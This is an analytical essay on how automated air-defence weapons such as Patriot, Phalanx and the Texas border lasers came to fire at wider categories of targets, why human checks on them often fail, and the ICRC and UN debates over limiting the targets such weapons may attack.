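By 2003 conditions had changed again. Iraq fired only a few missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft. Hawley told his director that these were accidents waiting to happen from the day crews first switched to automatic mode and assumed that nothing more was needed.

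Much of this account rests on the word of its narrator, who turns out to have been right. But the Defense Science Board separately reached a similar diagnosis, that Patriot's procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The order of events also supports him. No single step looks reckless. The Army had a reason to keep the borrowed logic in reserve and a better reason to add ballistic missiles, and the result seemed to work in a war. But the Army apparently never went back to the 1984 guidance to ask whether the reasons for it still held.

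After the second aircraft was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order narrowed the target category, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

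### Phalanx, from missiles to boats, mortars and drones

Phalanx's target categories widened mainly by extension, and the Navy and Army usually added equipment to suit the new targets. The dates and equipment in this table come from NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

| Date | Place | Targets | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | US warships | Anti-ship missiles | Search radar and tracking radar, after trials at sea from 1973 |
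| 1999–2000 | US warships | Small surface craft | An electro-optical sight that shows the operator the target |
| Summer 2005 | Bases in Iraq | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs | A separate control station, and rounds that destroy themselves in the air |

The original profile discards any object that is moving away, could not manoeuvre to hit the ship, or has a speed outside a set minimum and maximum. An operator can widen the profile in a few seconds by changing the speed limits at the console, without a new version of the gun or any review. If an operator lowers the minimum speed to catch a slow drone, a helicopter on the same course may qualify too.

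Extending the target category to small boats took more than a new speed limit, because most boats in busy waters are fishing or trading and may pass close to a warship for ordinary reasons. Radar can measure a boat's course and speed but cannot show whether it carries nets or explosives. A sight lets an operator look at the boat, but looking is not always enough. In October 2000, the crew of USS Cole, in harbour at Aden, saw an approaching boat and mistook it for a harbour craft, and the attack killed 17 of them.

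The land version, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), is the best example of a deliberate extension. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Expert Meeting* (2016) summarises a talk about it by Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Forces in Iraq identified the need in 2004, and the system went through the Pentagon's usual acquisition process, with repeated legal and safety reviews. The designers connected the gun to equipment that detects attacks and warns people on the base. Hall said the system had stopped hundreds of attacks since 2005 and had "simply worked as intended".

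Hall was speaking for the armed forces that use the weapon, and the summary of his talk gives no count of mistaken shots. Still, the extension was probably less risky than it sounds. A mortar bomb follows an arc that no aircraft flies, so a computer with good tracking data should seldom confuse the two. The larger danger on land was that the Army's bullets could fall on a city, rather than into the sea as the Navy's do, and the self-destroying rounds dealt with that.

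In January 2022, a C-RAM gun at Baghdad's airport shot down two armed drones heading for an American site. The use was legitimate and may have saved lives. But a propeller-driven drone flies much more like a light aircraft than like a mortar bomb, so it was again difficult to tell targets from friendly aircraft, and the gun was at an airport. Adding drones to the target category therefore increased the risk to friendly aircraft more than adding mortar bombs had, although it may have looked like a smaller step because the gun already fired at things in the air.

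Other countries have gone further. Bode and Watts quote the Russian state arms exporter's description of the AK-630M-2, an upgraded naval gun of the same general type, which lists "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore" among its targets. The gun's basic job is to stop missiles, but the exporter also offers it for use against people. This weakens the common argument that treaties on autonomous weapons should leave out such guns because they attack munitions and not human beings. Navies do mostly use them against munitions, but nothing about the guns restricts them to that use.

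### Balloons and a border agency's drone

A category can also take in more objects because people start looking harder. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, the military adjusted its radars to show smaller and slower objects that it had been filtering out. Operators then saw many more objects, although the number in the sky had probably not increased since January. Within days, fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

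Lasers built to shoot down drones produced two similar cases in Texas in February 2026. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) borrowed a laser from the Army and fired it near Fort Bliss, outside El Paso, at what it took to be a Mexican cartel's drone. A US official told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. One of two sources for ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also called it a balloon. But Funk and Toropin (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *‘Our heads are exploding’* that the laser hit nothing. The balloon seems more likely, unless NPR and ABC relied on the same official. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not been consulted, closed the airspace over El Paso for several hours.

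Two weeks later, on 25 February, soldiers used the same type of laser to shoot down a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the south-east. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and was flying in military airspace. Nobody was hurt in either case. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate (Reuters, 2026).

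The change of setting explains much of what went wrong. A unit on a battlefield can often assume that a small drone it doesn't recognise is dangerous, but on the Texas border the drone may belong to another branch of the same government. Funk and Toropin cite official figures of more than 27,000 drone detections within 500 metres of the border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day, though one drone may account for several detections. Cartels use drones there mostly to carry drugs and watch the Border Patrol. The meaning of "threatening" had therefore widened as well, from its usual wartime sense of a drone that may be about to attack to one that can also include possible smuggling.

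The law had not kept pace with all of this. A lawyer for the drone industry's trade association told Altman and Newdick that the relevant statute lets the military stop drones that threaten its installations and missions, but not police domestic airspace generally. About a year and a half earlier, officials at Northern Command, which coordinates the military's domestic defence against drones, had said that weapons such as lasers were not yet an option inside the country. Someone evidently chose to change that policy, so the use of lasers did not result from gradual drift. But the people who made that decision, or those who carried it out, had not arranged for a laser crew to know when a friendly agency was flying nearby.

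The military can reasonably answer its critics that the drones are real and the lasers work. In late August it used an Army high-energy laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Within two weeks the total had reached 11, and military officials said that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75 percent (CBS News, 2026, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*). These are the military's own figures, and a fall over two weeks might only mean that smugglers were waiting or had gone elsewhere. But if the figures are roughly right, the laser was useful by September.

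Llanos (2026) reports in *U.S. Military Uses New Laser Technology to Down ‘Cartel-Linked’ Drones* that Northern Command called the August operation the first high-energy laser strike on cartel-linked drones. If that is correct, none of the shots in February hit a cartel drone. That fits the reports of a balloon and a CBP drone, but not the government's February announcement that a cartel drone had caused the El Paso closure and that "the threat has been neutralized".

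### Do unspoken norms follow from practice?

Bode and Watts make the broadest argument that habit matters. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, used by at least 60 states and dating from the 1970s onwards. Of these, 11 are short-range, 11 defend a wider area and 6 stop ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's targets, upgrades and automatic functions. They also looked for how quickly each system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough measures of how much room it leaves for a person. They then studied four cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including those involving the Vincennes and Patriot.

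*Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's 2021 study of air defence systems, concludes that decades of using these systems have created an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate. As computers took over more tasks, operators became supervisors with very little to do and almost no time to do it in. Militaries came to see this as normal. Diplomats may now negotiate a rule requiring "meaningful" human control, but Bode and Watts argue that practice has already lowered the standard for what counts as meaningful.

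Their argument is more about the operator's role than about lists of targets, but the two are connected. A force that has accepted a nominal human check on missiles is likely to accept the same check for drones. A weak check, as in the example of the 100 tracks, also lets more mistaken targets through.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Bode and Watts relied on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and they acknowledge that they cannot be sure what the systems actually do. Two years later, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* (2023), Watts told a parliamentary inquiry that such research generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. This is a serious limitation for a study of how much that role has shrunk. Bode and Watts also chose some systems because those systems had been involved in well-known disasters, which is a sensible way to study how failures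 happen but cannot show how often they occur.

An unspoken norm is also hard to test, because officials' silence about it fits the theory but also fits many other explanations. A government citing an old weapon as a reason to accept a new one would be better evidence. The United States has come close to this. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples where less human involvement may be more appropriate, and predicts that more such situations will arise as the technology improves.

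Bode and Watts seem to be right that the old systems serve as precedents, but in this case at least the norm is explicit, because the American government openly stated and defended it. Even opponents of autonomous weapons have partly accepted it. Bode and Watts point out that in a 2020 document the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots considered Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome to be within the bounds of meaningful human control.

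The American paper also argues on the merits that a machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner can, and that a person who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement anyway. Hawley, who is not an enthusiast for automation, agrees that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once needs a highly automated system, and that operators who trust it too little can also get people killed. Something may still have been lost as practice changed, but a norm can spread because it works, and the change is not in itself a reason to reverse it.

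### Telling a decision from drift

American policy contains a fairly good test, at least on paper. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in its 2023 version, requires senior officials to review a modified autonomous weapon again if its intended targets or operating environment fall outside the earlier approval. They must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The test covers extending the weapon to new targets, and it covers a changed environment if someone plans the change as part of a modification.

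The test is weaker when a unit takes an unmodified weapon somewhere new. A separate rule, described in the 2018 American paper, requires commanders to use weapons in keeping with their design, testing and approval. That should catch such cases, but only if the commander notices that the surroundings have changed. The rule also does little about habit, because crews can come to rely on a feature the system has always had, as Patriot crews did with automatic mode.

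The 2012 version of the same directive also allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships and bases with people in them against sudden or very large attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. These weapons did not need the senior review, and the 2023 version kept a similar exemption. The permission is defined by the kind of attack, with few limits on the kind of target. It can cover missiles, mortar bombs and drones, so a force can add one of these to its targets without rewriting the permission.

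People disagree even about which weapons the policy covers and what "autonomous weapons" means. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to move faster, and a memo described in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) aims to reform its lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. That is understandable, given how quickly drones change. A short review can be adequate, but only if it covers what else flies where the weapon will be used.

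Approval alone doesn't make a change well considered. Hawley describes automatic mode as a course the Army had chosen after 1991, so in a sense somebody decided on it, but the decision lacked a comparison of the old conditions with the new ones. A considered change should leave a record of the new targets and places, who approved them, and the results of tests that included harmless objects likely to be there. For the Texas lasers, those tests would have needed to include balloons and CBP's own drones. If nobody can produce such a record, the change probably happened without a decision, or with one so careless that it was hardly different.

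When a target category widens through habit, it needs a different check, because there may be no moment when anyone proposes a change. Units could log every use of an exception, and once the exception accounts for most of the firing, a senior officer would have to adopt it as the rule or stop it. Alternatively, each exception could expire after a few months unless someone renews it. But in wartime, a battery could then lose permission for automatic mode on the morning of a missile attack, and officers might sign renewals without reading them. Logging is safer in both respects, because it doesn't itself take permission away from the crew, and a record of automatic mode in use every day makes it hard to call that mode an emergency measure.

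## Whether a human check corrects a bad target category

A record of how crews use a weapon can show that its target category has widened, but it doesn't prevent the next mistaken shot. Forces usually rely on a person to do that by reviewing the computer's choice before the weapon fires. American commanders added such a review after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003. The new review contributed to a second accident ten days later, when Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

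### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Hawley gives the most detailed account. After the Tornado, commanders had the batteries drop their launchers to standby, a state in which they could not fire. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so their computers went on choosing targets, but no missile could leave until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot. The effect of an order to make the launchers ready now depended on the mode:

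| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April a Patriot computer showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or, under pressure, forgot what it meant.

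The same order would have done what the officer intended in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode only the standby setting was preventing a launch, so readying the launchers with a missile track on the screen caused them to fire. The officer who gave the order was in a different unit from the crews whose settings determined its effect. A rule that each battery report its mode before readying a launcher might have exposed the problem, though the report would have taken a few seconds.

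Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew it was shooting at a jet. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys a target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it approaches. Hawley thinks the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

In the official version, by contrast, the launch was intentional and the object on the screen was the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary that CENTCOM released 20 months after the event. According to the summary, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier, when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The command centre then ordered the batteries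 to launch two missiles.

The two versions may conflict less than they appear to. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 could therefore have caused the false track without being the object the computer was tracking. The versions are harder to reconcile on whether the launch was intended or accidental. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, which fits an accidental launch slightly better, but the published summary gave no details.

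If the jet itself met the criteria for a ballistic missile, tighter criteria in the target profile might have saved it. If the system instead fired at a ghost track that looked like a ballistic missile, criteria that excluded the track might also have excluded real missiles.

On either account, agreement between units made the error worse. According to the CENTCOM summary, the matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident" they were all seeing the same hostile missile. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and if interference between radars created the track, the second battery may have helped cause it.

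An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. CENTCOM evidently took a similar view, since its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### More control for the operators?

The Defense Science Board wanted "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley also wants better displays and training but is much less hopeful about what a supervisor can do.

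His argument starts with how automation changes the operator's job. Somebody who used to control each step now watches a computer do it and must step in when it goes wrong. People are poor at staying alert for something that almost never happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' work in an email after the shootdowns as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." When something does go wrong, an operator who has only been watching takes longer to notice the problem and work out what is happening. The skills needed to take over have also faded from lack of use.

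The supervisor of an automated system needs more training than an operator who controls it by hand, because the supervisor has to understand the system better. The Army had cut training after 1991. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. American law had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he found that developers and users could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

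After 2003, the Army accepted that the computer could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a track's label. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

More experience may not be enough. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper on over-reliance on machines, describes a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem because the automation had not alerted them. If a computer is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who never checks it will almost always be right too, and years of routine work will reinforce the habit. Hawley recommends practice on "tough cases", although he admits that simulators cannot easily prepare people for extreme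 situations and that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job.

### Software that shut out its users

Ding looks for the cause in the software's design, years earlier. The Pentagon usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, contractors build the system to meet them, and users try it only near the end. By then a basic change is too expensive. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

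His best evidence comes from Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the Aegis contractor, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems of this kind. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and says he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without this indicator, operators had to subtract altitude readings from different moments themselves during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours.

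For contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that worked closely with its users. When the software began to fail during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit repaired it within 12 hours. This single success with a scheduling tool is weak evidence about weapons.

The theory explains bad displays better than it explains the F/A-18 shootdown. Ding grants that this shootdown is the one that best fits a rival theory, "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail through interactions nobody foresaw. Users can also ask for the wrong thing. Hawley recalls that some in the Army preferred automatic mode even before Patriot entered service. Earlier consultation would have helped most if it had included operators who knew crowded airspace and had tried the system on ambiguous tracks.

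### Right data and a wrong reading

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real human control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them. And they must be able to abort an attack and to examine the computer's choice critically, which requires information from beyond the system's own output. In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 case fails the first condition because the officer did not realise what "ready" would do.

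The USS Vincennes case is a harder test because the ship's computer had the correct altitude and a civilian code while the crew reported a descending F-14. The crew poorly understood both the equipment and the situation. But an operator who distrusted the computer would not have corrected the altitude error, since the computer was right. The captain needed somebody to check the crew's spoken reports against the recorded data.

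Bode and Watts describe the incident as a case of too little trust in the system, in contrast to Patriot. (They write that the instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but this is evidently a slip, since it was climbing.) "Too little trust" doesn't quite fit either, because the officer advising the captain on air threats never looked at the correct altitude, so he did not reject it. Extra sources of information could also do harm, because the false F-14 report came from a separate IFF box and then gained credibility as people repeated it. The condition about scrutiny would be more useful if it covered everything that reaches the decision-maker, including what other people say.

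Jaffe's indicator might have helped, but only on a display that somebody was watching.

### Automation bias in Patriot, Aegis and an experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. The opposite tendency, rejecting a computer's good advice, is called algorithm aversion. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems can automate much the same steps, from identification to firing. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone.

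Both arrangements failed. The study also notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label, so requiring authorisation did not by itself produce a real check. The study overstates the Vincennes case when it says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded data that pointed to an airliner, but an operator acting under orders had labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy".

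Scepticism about equipment may achieve little, as a 1991 Navy training manual quoted in the study shows. The manual warns that the IFF may be faulty and tells crews to try other units for a reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor could doubt the equipment, as instructed, and still treat the lack of a correct reply as grounds to fire.

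Experiments are useful because two services and a few disasters cannot show how much each policy contributed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 earlier participants of similar age who had attended university.

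Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

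In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), and the matched civilians did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). Both totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

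The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and an AI gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number of trials in the analysis, 516. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the correct advice, and keeping a right answer is not aversion.

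The result for wrong advice is more persuasive, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they took the test three years after the civilians, and they knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, although the difference in how the groups responded to wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The cadets responded sensibly to information about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system without making any such distinction.

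The cadets also had a view of the aircraft, which the Patriot crews lacked. The experiment shows that some people can resist bad advice when they have evidence of their own, but it does not test reviewers who have only the advice.

### Taking away the authority to fire

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force ordered Patriot units to get its permission for every shot. Asking for permission can help because an Air Force controller may have evidence that the battery doesn't, such as which friendly aircraft are in the area.

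Asking for permission took time. If a crew has 60 seconds to engage a ballistic missile and permission takes 90, the battery may not fire in time even if the controller would have agreed. This is why Hawley thought the order took Patriot out of the fight. Under the new rule, each of its nine earlier engagements of ballistic missiles would have depended on a quick answer from someone else.

An exemption for ballistic missiles would still have allowed the shot at the F/A-18, because the aircraft was labeled a ballistic missile. A safer exemption would require a separate sign of a launch, such as a warning from a sensor outside the Patriot network. The battery would then lose time only when a missile arrived without a warning, though that delay could be fatal.

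### A reviewer who sees only the label

Take again the computer that labels 100 tracks as missiles, and suppose that the 10 wrong labels are all on friendly aircraft. A reviewer who sees only the word "missile" 100 times cannot tell which 10 are wrong. If the reviewer rejects half of them at random, the crew spares 5 aircraft but also lets 45 missiles through, and one in ten of the remaining shots is still at an aircraft. More caution changes the number of shots but not the proportion that are mistakes. (A person who approves an AI agent's action from a one-line description has much the same problem.)

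Such a reviewer can still catch some errors. An officer who knows that firing is forbidden in a certain area can stop a shot there, whatever the target's label. The officer can also suspend automatic fire if the system keeps labeling objects as missiles but no missiles land. But neither kind of knowledge helps the officer pick out the one friendly aircraft among several real missiles.

Someone with outside knowledge sometimes intervenes in time. The AI Incident Database includes an account by a reporter named Riggs, who was with Patriot units in 2003 and saw screens fill with spurious missile tracks. In one command post, the officers were watching their displays when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" It is unclear from the account what he knew, but he evidently had a reason to doubt the screens, and the officers did not. The sailors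 on watch in USS Gettysburg, by contrast, did not know that their own IFF was faulty.

Commanders can test a check before they depend on it by inserting false missile labels into exercises without telling the crews, then comparing how often the crews reject true and false labels. If crews reject both at the same rate, the review adds delay without improving the choice of targets. The exercise has to include the screens, communications and time limits that crews would have in combat, because a reviewer who does well with ten minutes and a list of friendly flights may not do well with one minute and no radio.

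## Legal limits on the types of target a machine may attack

A person who reviews each shot often has too little time or information to stop a mistake. Some lawyers and governments therefore want stricter rules on what people may set an automated weapon to attack.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, allows forces to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An officer who aims at a particular tank can judge whether it is a military objective. When an officer switches a Phalanx gun to automatic mode, he doesn't know what will set it off or when, so he cannot judge each object individually. He instead approves attacks on a class of objects, which includes everything that meets the gun's target profile while the gun is on.

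### Approving a class in advance

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published the position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in 2025 and reissued it with a summary in March 2026. The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Mines meet this definition, as do guns like Phalanx in automatic mode.

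The ICRC reasons that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and that nobody chooses targets after the weapon is activated. People must therefore make the judgement before activation, and it must cover "any and all possible strikes", whatever triggers them, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC counts each strike as an attack that began at activation, and cites a treaty on landmines under which several rules on attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine.

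The wording of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty, is also disputed. It requires forces to direct each attack at "a specific military objective", which on a strict reading means that somebody must have a particular tank in mind, though a looser reading would allow "enemy tanks in this valley tonight". SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, has described this disagreement over whether a class of targets can qualify. The strict reading would seem to outlaw Phalanx's automatic mode, which even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has accepted. The looser reading sets no obvious limit, since "enemy vehicles in this country this year" is also a class. The ICRC in effect accepts that people can approve some classes in advance and tries to limit which ones.

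### A missile, a lorry and a bridge

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means intended future use. Most of the examples below come from the ICRC.

| Ground | Example | What a sensor would have to detect |
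|---|---|---|
| Nature | A missile, tank or warship | Its shape, speed, sound or heat |
| Location | A hill | Whether holding that ground matters to the battle |
| Use | A hotel housing troops, or a lorry carrying them | Who is inside at that moment |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy plans to do |

Sensors are better suited to objects that are military by nature, because these objects usually look or sound different from civilian ones and their legal status seldom changes between the weapon's activation and the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger this weapon. But a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

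Better recognition would not solve the problem of changing status, which arises with lorries but not with warships. Suppose an army borrows a civilian lorry for two hours a day to carry soldiers, and a weapon that recognises this lorry perfectly is active for 24 hours. If the lorry is equally likely to meet the weapon at any hour, there is an 11 in 12 chance that the weapon will strike it while it is a civilian object.

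Limiting targets to objects that are "military by nature" does not separate friendly objects from enemy ones. The ICRC's list of such objects includes fighter jets, and in 1988 both Iran and the US Navy flew F-14s. The limit therefore helps most with classification, and a force must still identify which side an object belongs to.

### The ICRC and Article 36 proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, calls this a "two-tier" approach. The bans would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that target people directly. Forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, keep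 the weapons away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can switch the weapons off.

The case for banning machine attacks on people rests on how quickly and subtly a person's status can change. A soldier becomes protected when he surrenders or when wounds leave him defenceless. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and shoot. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses protection while doing so, even though their movements may be identical.

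The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines is a precedent for limiting targets by type. The distinction is imperfect because vehicles have people in them. A tank crew can try to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank will not detect the attempt. But a tank is at least a fairly stable object for a weapon to recognise.

Moyes, whose paper for Article 36 explains target profiles, also proposes banning profiles that represent people and systems that change their own target conditions. The second ban follows from his view that a commander must know everything a profile includes, which nobody can know if the system can change the profile itself. The ICRC raises the same concern about weapons that continue to learn after activation. A sailor who changes the speed limits on a Phalanx console also changes the target conditions, but the sailor knows about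 the change.

The ICRC says that its limit on target types reflects present practice and would work best if states adopted it before practice changes. This supports acting before category drift makes a limit harder to agree on. But practice has already changed more than the ICRC's statement suggests. Navies have adapted Phalanx for use against small boats, and forces on land now fire at drones.

### The case for relying on existing law

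Turkey stated the opposing view on the last day of UN expert talks in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, its delegate said the references to human judgement and control in the experts' text set no legal standards beyond existing law. The delegate also said these references should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

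The ICRC's own analysis partly supports this position. An officer who activates a weapon when he could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it already breaks the law, and the ICRC accepts that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already impose many of its proposed limits. A new rule on target types would then mainly forbid uses that a careful commander could justify, such as an attack on lorries in a desert where every vehicle within 100 kilometres belongs to the enemy.

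The ICRC argues that states disagree about what existing law requires, so a specific rule would give weapon designers and commanders more certainty. This seems right, though incomplete. An inspector can more easily check a list of permitted targets than assess a commander's judgement about all possible strikes.

Air defence raises a harder objection to the ICRC's limit. The boat in the USS Cole attack looked like a harbour craft and was military only because of how the attackers used it. The same is true of a shop-bought drone fitted with explosives. The armed drone is arguably a weapon by nature, but radar cannot detect that it is armed, so the target profile would have to include unarmed drones as well. Under the ICRC's limit, crews would probably have to authorise each shot at such targets, which is reasonable for one drone but much less so for 50 arriving together.

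### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, usually through a group of governmental experts. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states "should" limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope" and number of attacks, and restrict these weapons to "military objects". The draft does not define that phrase, and the treaty term is "military objectives", which includes a lorry carrying soldiers. "Military objects" might mean only things that are military by nature, or the wording might just be loose.

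In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called the group's latest draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It argued, however, that any future treaty would need several further elements, including a ban on targeting people and an explicit rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

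The report also distinguishes a class of targets from particular ones. Before the report's adoption, the group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. This distinction clarifies which systems the description covers, but doesn't establish whether an attack on a class of targets is lawful.

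The chair added that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Patriot in automatic mode therefore seems to fit the description even when its operators intend it only for missiles, because it can kill an aircraft's crew without an operator choosing the target.

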